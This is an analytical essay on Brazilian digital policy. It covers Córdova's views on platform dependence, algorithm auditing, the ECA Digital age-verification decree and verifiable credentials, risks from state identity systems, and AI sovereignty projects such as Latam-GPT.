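WhatsApp does seem to carry false rumours to people, as Casaes and Córdova argued, but three weeks with fewer of them did not change most people's beliefs. The experiment provides little evidence about what years of using a free app might do, and it did not test zero-rating. A survey of 700 people also could not detect rare but terrible cases like the one in the brief in which a mob killed Fabiane de Jesus after a local Facebook page with 50,000 followers spread a false story about a kidnapper of babies. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the idea that WhatsApp decides elections than against the idea that it is dangerous.

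### Does the argument fit AI in 2026?

In 2020 Córdova was talking mainly about platforms that recommend songs and videos, where data about users are the obvious advantage. The companies that build today's large AI models also need data, but they depend at least as much on computing power and on research methods, many of which they keep secret. Even if a government made every Brazilian's data portable, a local start-up could still lack the chips to train a leading model. The digital markets bill may not help much either, because one of its criteria for designating a company is that it operates in a multi-sided market, such as one that brings buyers and sellers together. A company that only sells access to a chatbot could meet the revenue threshold and still escape designation.

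The position of poorer countries has improved in another respect, because some knowledge of AI is no longer held only by a few companies. Some developers, including Moonshot in China, Mistral in France and Nvidia in the United States, publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of at least some of their models. Anyone with suitable computers can download such a model, run it and adapt it. A Brazilian hospital could use one without sending patients' records abroad, and the developer could not switch it off.

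Downloadable models only partly reduce dependence on a few companies. The best ones are some months behind the best closed models, and running a large model takes expensive hardware, which a hospital may have to rent from Amazon or Microsoft. The developer can also withhold the next version. Published weights let people use a model but, unlike a patent, don't explain how to build another. A downloaded model also retains any prejudice it learned, although local engineers can test for it and retrain the model.

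### What pessimism leaves out

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, thinks the tech debate pays too little attention to what people in the South gain from technology. In D+C's *Why the Global South can't afford tech pessimism*, she calls pessimism "a privilege for those who can afford to despair". She isn't replying to Córdova. Her examples include Afghan women, shut out of education by the Taliban, who use AI tools to learn and talk, and gay people in countries that criminalise homosexuality, who can ask a chatbot whether their feelings are normal. She also mentions children whose parents can't help with homework or pay for a tutor. She says AI makes mistakes but is better than no support at all.

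Arora also blames the "hyper-concentration of power in very few hands", so she and Córdova agree about much of the problem. They would disagree about whether to count the benefits of WhatsApp. Casaes and Córdova mention the lessons and medical appointments on WhatsApp as signs of how much Brazilians depended on it. But the lessons and appointments also helped people who could not afford a larger data plan, and Casaes and Córdova do not weigh in their brief that a ban on zero-rating would take some of that help away.

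Arora's examples are anecdotes, however, and free technology is not always better than nothing. The Brazilians who found honey recommended for Zika also lacked good medical information, and a false cure can be worse than none if it keeps someone away from a doctor. How much free technology helps people whom public services have failed depends heavily on its accuracy, which was poor for Zika in Portuguese. The benefits also don't require so few companies to hold so much power, since the same help is just as useful to a schoolchild whether or not it comes from a Silicon Valley chatbot. D+C cites Lelapa AI, which builds tools for African languages that use fewer resources.

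## What does she want countries like Brazil to build for themselves?

Córdova wants Brazil to build institutions that can check how companies' algorithms behave, and public systems for some tasks that would otherwise go to companies handling personal data. She does not ask for a Brazilian rival to ChatGPT or YouTube in any of the texts discussed here. She has worked on two Brazilian projects that show what local engineers can do, one to check politicians' expenses and one to check people's ages.

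### Testing algorithms instead of opening them

In 2020 Valente asked her whether complex algorithms, such as machine learning systems, could be made transparent. She called the debate a little naive, because people imagined they could "open" an algorithm like a box and understand everything inside. She said it would be more realistic to create new institutions that see the results of evaluations and act as a bridge between society and the companies.

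Most people would learn very little from a machine learning system's published weights, but evaluators can test how the system behaves. They might give a hiring system thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the decision changes. A regulator can understand that count without understanding the weights.

Her proposal does not specify who would run the tests. If a company tests its own system and reports the results, the institution sees only what the company chose to measure. The independent audits she supported in 2025 would help if someone can act on what the auditors find. She has not said whether her institutions should be able to fine a company or take a product off the market.

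Her profile in the directory of the A+ Alliance, a network for gender equality in AI, adds two safeguards from her work with governments in low- and middle-income countries. Teams should look for bias while they are still testing a tool, and people should have ways to complain, such as "the right to have a human review machine results". Early testing might show that a welfare system rejects women more often than men with the same income, but it won't catch every individual error, such as confusing a woman with her sister. A human reviewer can correct that mistake if they have enough time to read the file and the authority to overrule the machine.

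### Checking politicians' expenses

Operação Serenata de Amor, the project Córdova led, began in 2016 with three Brazilians who were tired of seeing AI applied mostly to advertising, according to a talk summary from the Applied Machine Learning Days conference. They named it after a popular Brazilian chocolate, as a reference to a Swedish scandal about a politician who had bought chocolate and other things with a government card.

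Members of Brazil's lower house can claim back costs such as meals, fuel and travel, and the house publishes the claims. The project's program, nicknamed Rosie, compared claims and flagged unusual ones, such as a meal far above the usual price or same-day purchases in cities too far apart to visit in a day. Some checks used simple rules instead of machine learning, such as whether the company on a receipt was still in business. The team then posted suspicious cases on Twitter, as it explained in VICE's *Scientists Are Using Twitter to Battle Brazil's Congressional Corruption*.

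Within a few months the project had reported 216 members of Congress for suspicious expenses. It had flagged over a million reais for further investigation, but politicians had returned only a few thousand. An odd claim can be legitimate, and the project had no power to make anyone repay. The threat of exposure may have discouraged more claims than it reversed, although these figures can't show that.

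The project was cheap by the standards of AI. Rights CoLab's *Operação Serenata de Amor* describes a crowdfunded team of 10 employees and more than 600 volunteers. They needed the government to publish its spending, but didn't need a leading AI model. According to *The Digitalisation of Anti-Corruption in Brazil*, both citizens and "tech-savvy public officials" developed the country's new anti-corruption tools.

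### Why she opposes face scans as the default

Brazil's law on protecting children online, known as the ECA Digital, dates from September 2025. Decree 12.880, which Córdova helped to shape, fills in the details. Businesses that offer gambling, alcohol or pornography online have to check users' ages and can't rely on users to state their own.

The easy way to comply is to pay an identity company to scan each user's face and documents. In her 2026 post, yaso concedes that this "works, in the narrow sense", but argues that it could create the kind of data infrastructure the law is supposed to prevent. A betting site needs to know only whether a customer is an adult, but a scanned identity card also reveals their name, photograph, date of birth and document number. If face scans leak, people can't replace their faces.

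She also calls age verification an anti-censorship problem but doesn't explain why. Presumably people will avoid lawful but embarrassing or political material if they have to reveal who they are to prove their age.

She doesn't mention that face scans can admit adults without paperwork, because the software estimates age from a face and needs no document, account or name. But it is unreliable for people close to 18, and users have to trust the company to delete the picture.

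### What the decree forbids

Article 24 of Imprensa Nacional's *Decreto Nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) sets limits on every method of checking age. Companies must collect as little data as possible and may not use it for any other purpose, including behavioural profiles. Nobody may trace a person's identity or history of checks. A company that collects a document may keep only the age or age band, and must delete the rest immediately and irreversibly.

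Córdova's summary differs from this text in a few places. She writes that the decree prohibits continuous automated sharing of data, but the text prohibits sharing that is "contínuo, automatizado e irrestrito" (continuous, automated and unrestricted). A company could argue that the decree allows automated sharing with some restriction.

The decree's rule on deletion is stricter than Córdova suggests. She warns that the ban covers the document but not everything a system derives from it, yet the text also forbids keeping the "informação" (information). Her warning is most convincing for faces, because the rule is about documents and a numerical template that a system makes from a selfie seems to fall outside it. The general limits on collection and reuse still apply to such a template.

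She is pleased that the decree gives preference to verifiable credentials. These are digitally signed statements, such as "over 18", that a website can check without seeing the underlying document. The preference appears in Article 25, on how app stores and operating systems should check ages, and is not a requirement. The decree's definition of age checks also includes biometrics.

Article 25 also requires app stores and operating systems to send other services an "age signal", free of charge and without the user's identity or exact birth date. This saves every app from collecting documents, but it makes Google and Apple, which run the main app stores and phone systems, the gatekeepers for a Brazilian law. Córdova mentions the requirement but not this drawback.

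### One check, step by step

Córdova argued that Brazil's Ministry of Management should issue the credentials. Suppose it does, and a 19-year-old in Recife wants to open an account with a betting site.

1. She logs in to gov.br, the government's online services platform, and asks for a credential. The ministry (the issuer) finds her birth date in official records, writes "over 18" and signs the statement with a secret key.
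2. A wallet app on her phone stores the signed statement. She is now the holder.
3. The betting site (the verifier) asks for proof of age. She agrees, and the wallet sends the statement with its signature.
4. The site tests the signature with the ministry's public key, which anyone can download. The test fails if someone has forged or altered the statement. The site does not need to contact the ministry.

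The site receives confirmation that the user is an adult but not her name, and the ministry does not find out that she gambles. Gomes and Cavalcanti, of the Federal University of Ouro Preto, have built a small prototype that works on the same principle. It checks an official source once, and the user then controls a reusable credential.

If the wallet shows the same signature to a betting site and a dating site in the fourth step, the two companies can compare records and find that they share a customer. To avoid this, the wallet could hold a batch of credentials with different signatures and use each one once. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a valid signature exists without revealing it.

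### Where a credential can leak

Córdova sees the main privacy risks in how credentials are requested and renewed, not in the standard itself. If people request a credential only when they need it, the ministry can guess what they are about to do. If credentials expire, each renewal gives the ministry another record of the person's activity.

Cancelling credentials, for instance after someone steals a phone, can leak even more. If the betting site asks the ministry whether a credential is still valid, the ministry learns where the owner is using it, which the design was meant to hide. The site can avoid this by downloading the whole list of cancelled credentials and searching it privately.

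Reducing some of these risks increases others. A long-lasting credential needs few renewals, but a thief can use it for longer. The choice is fairly easy for age, because someone who has turned 18 will always be at least 18. A credential that proves someone's current job would need more frequent checks.

Shared phones are a separate problem, because a 12-year-old who borrows his mother's unlocked phone can also use her proof that she is over 18. The wallet could ask for a fingerprint every time. That would mean using biometrics again, though the fingerprint could stay on the phone.

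Córdova wants the data protection agency, the ANPD, to look for hidden leaks when it certifies age-checking systems. Its tests should check whether a system keeps any lasting representation of a person, and whether the issuer's logs or cancellation checks reveal where people go. An agency that did this would resemble the kind of institution she described in 2020, although she doesn't make the connection. The decree lets the ANPD certify systems itself or recognise other bodies to do it, so the quality of certification depends heavily on how independent those bodies are.

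### How far has Brazil got?

Dataprev, the state data company, is developing the system using MOSIP, an open-source identity platform that began in India, and Inji, MOSIP's set of credential tools. Anyone can inspect the code, and Dataprev can modify its own copy. Córdova supports the choice because she thinks identity infrastructure should be "public, auditable, and not extracting value from the data it handles". Open code makes a system easier to audit, but a company could still run the same software and sell what it learned. Only the operator's conduct and rules like Article 24 can prevent that.

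The government was still building the system in June 2026, according to Coutinho's *ECA Digital acelera criação de infraestrutura nacional de credenciais verificáveis* (2026). *Proteção Infantil na Internet*, a presentation by the justice ministry (Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública), lists a commitment to develop an age-verification solution by December 2026.

By 10 June the ANPD had begun checking whether companies verified ages, as Jornal de Brasília's *ANPD começa a fiscalizar se empresas verificam idade de usuários online* (2026) reported. The free public option was not ready yet, so companies had a reason to buy commercial checks, and those that have paid for one may not switch. Under the decree, the ministry "may" offer a public tool but doesn't have to. Participants in a forum run by the institute ITS Rio thought it most promising for public tools and private credential services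 to coexist.

Civil society is calling for measures similar to those Córdova wants. In July, Data Privacy Brasil (2026) urged that guidance on age checks prioritize designs that protect privacy, including verifiable credentials, and rule out using data from the checks to train AI models.

An earlier project is a reason for caution. Córdova recalls that the management ministry built a small prototype of credentials for lending, but nobody adopted it. It was probably part of a scheme, described by Biometric Update, for seven million farmers to apply for loans using credentials for their land documents. The prototype was still useful, because the team that built it is now working on age verification.

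### When the state is the risk

A public system can fail its users as badly as a private one. Rafael Zanatta, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe how criminals took over his mother's gov.br account. Someone went to a social security office in the north-east, more than 3,000 kilometres from her home, gave her personal details and got a new password. The gang then downloaded her driving licence, opened a phone line in her name and redirected gov.br's security codes to it. A woman who looked like her opened a bank account in Natal.

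The gang tried to withdraw about US$80,000, most of it borrowed in a professor's name. A bank manager noticed that the customer posing as her had a Natal accent, although the professor came from the south. He found videos of her classes online and refused to pay.

Verifiable credentials would not have solved this. A signature proves that the ministry issued a statement, but not that the right person received it, so a thief with the password might have collected valid credentials. The manager's suspicion supports Córdova's case for human review, although the same suspicion could have stopped an honest customer who had moved from Natal.

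Zanatta also described Cortex, a federal surveillance system that draws on more than 160 databases. Criminals sold access to it on Telegram. He said the Federal Police found that people using it illegally had used the taxpayer numbers of 67 million Brazilians to hide their identities. Article 24 would not have stopped them, because it covers only age checks. A well-designed credential would at least give a system like Cortex very little new data to collect.

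Another risk is that people without the right documents or devices could be unable to get the age credential. By September 2026, 64 million people had the new national identity card, less than a third of the population. *Carteira de Identidade Nacional possibilita ter conta ouro no GOV.BR* (Nascimento, 2026) reported that 22 million of them had not used it to raise their gov.br account to the most secure level. People without the card might still get the credential, since it may also draw on taxpayer records, but they would need a suitable phone.

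Officials hope to use the same infrastructure for diplomas, health records and social benefits, where exclusion could do much more harm than being locked out of a betting site. Welfare recipients with no biometrics on file already have to get the new card by the end of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Brazil reveals timeline for mandatory biometrics registration, CIN card issuance*. So the public alternative to commercial face scans depends partly on biometrics that the state collects, often from poor people. Córdova does not address this in her post.

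Diehm and Royer (2026), in *The Digital Identity Event Horizon*, go much further and argue that digital identity makes whole societies brittle. Their best example is Estonia, where a flaw that went undetected for three years weakened more than 750,000 identity cards. Their example of money laundering at Danske Bank's Estonian branch is less convincing because, by their own account, the bank ignored red flags, and better identity cards would not have fixed that.

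Even they think people need trustworthy digital identity, but they recommend keeping its parts separate so that one breach is not catastrophic. A credential that reveals only that someone is over 18 fits this advice well. A national system for everything from diplomas to benefits could undermine that separation if every credential depends on one gov.br password.

### What AI sovereignty can mean

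The larger ambition behind projects like these is usually called "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's capacity to make its own decisions about the AI it uses, though Córdova doesn't use the term in these texts. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude that almost no country could control every layer of AI, from minerals and chips to data and models. Their chart of countries that lead in at least one layer includes none from Latin America. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies where it depends on others, spreads that dependence among several suppliers and insists on systems that work together.

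Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both think tanks behind the study, and might well prefer that governments keep buying from abroad. But Luca Belli, whose research project is at a law school in Rio de Janeiro, reaches much the same conclusion. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) calls self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries". He would judge a project by whether it gives a country more choices, makes it easier to change suppliers, and stays open without creating new weaknesses.

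Belli also warns that open code can leave a country dependent. Large companies build open components into their own products and keep most of the profit, while a state without engineers who can modify or audit the code remains a passive user.

Brazil's age credential does fairly well by these tests. Dataprev has engineers who can change the code, and open standards should make it easier to replace a supplier. Most of the remaining foreign dependence is in the phones, their operating systems and the bodies that set the standards. Checking a signature takes very little computing power, so Brazil can run the system without large numbers of scarce foreign chips. Training a leading AI model is far harder, and success with credentials would be little evidence that Brazil could do it.

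### Latam-GPT

Latin America's best-known attempt to build its own language model is Latam-GPT, which Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched in February 2026 with 65 institutions from 15 countries. It is meant to handle the region's dialects, history and culture, not to compete with the leading companies. Two development banks and Chile's science ministry paid for it.

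Levy Daniel (2026) points out in *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?* that the project's team started with Llama, a model whose weights Meta publishes, and trained it further. The team also used Amazon's cloud and built a chatbot on OpenAI's service to collect training data. Belli gives "national" systems built on externally controlled models as an example of sovereignty in name only.

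Some of these dependencies are more serious than others. OpenAI could raise its prices or cut off the chatbot, but Meta can't take back a copy of Llama that CENIA has already downloaded, and CENIA could move to another cloud with some effort.

By May 2026 the project had produced a model, a curated collection of regional text and an unusually broad network of institutions, but it had not released the datasets or published a plan for future funding. Levy Daniel also doubts that people will choose Latam-GPT over stronger models. Regional groups might still adapt it for narrower jobs, such as helping a public service understand local Spanish, but they would need their own engineers and computers.

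Levy Daniel suggests that the consortium could instead press the leading AI companies to train on its collection of texts. Latin Americans would get better answers from the models they already use, probably sooner and at less public expense. But this arrangement could repeat the pattern Córdova complained about in 2018, in which the region supplies the data and companies elsewhere keep most of the returns. Before sharing its texts, the consortium could ask for payment, cheaper access or the right to test the finished models.
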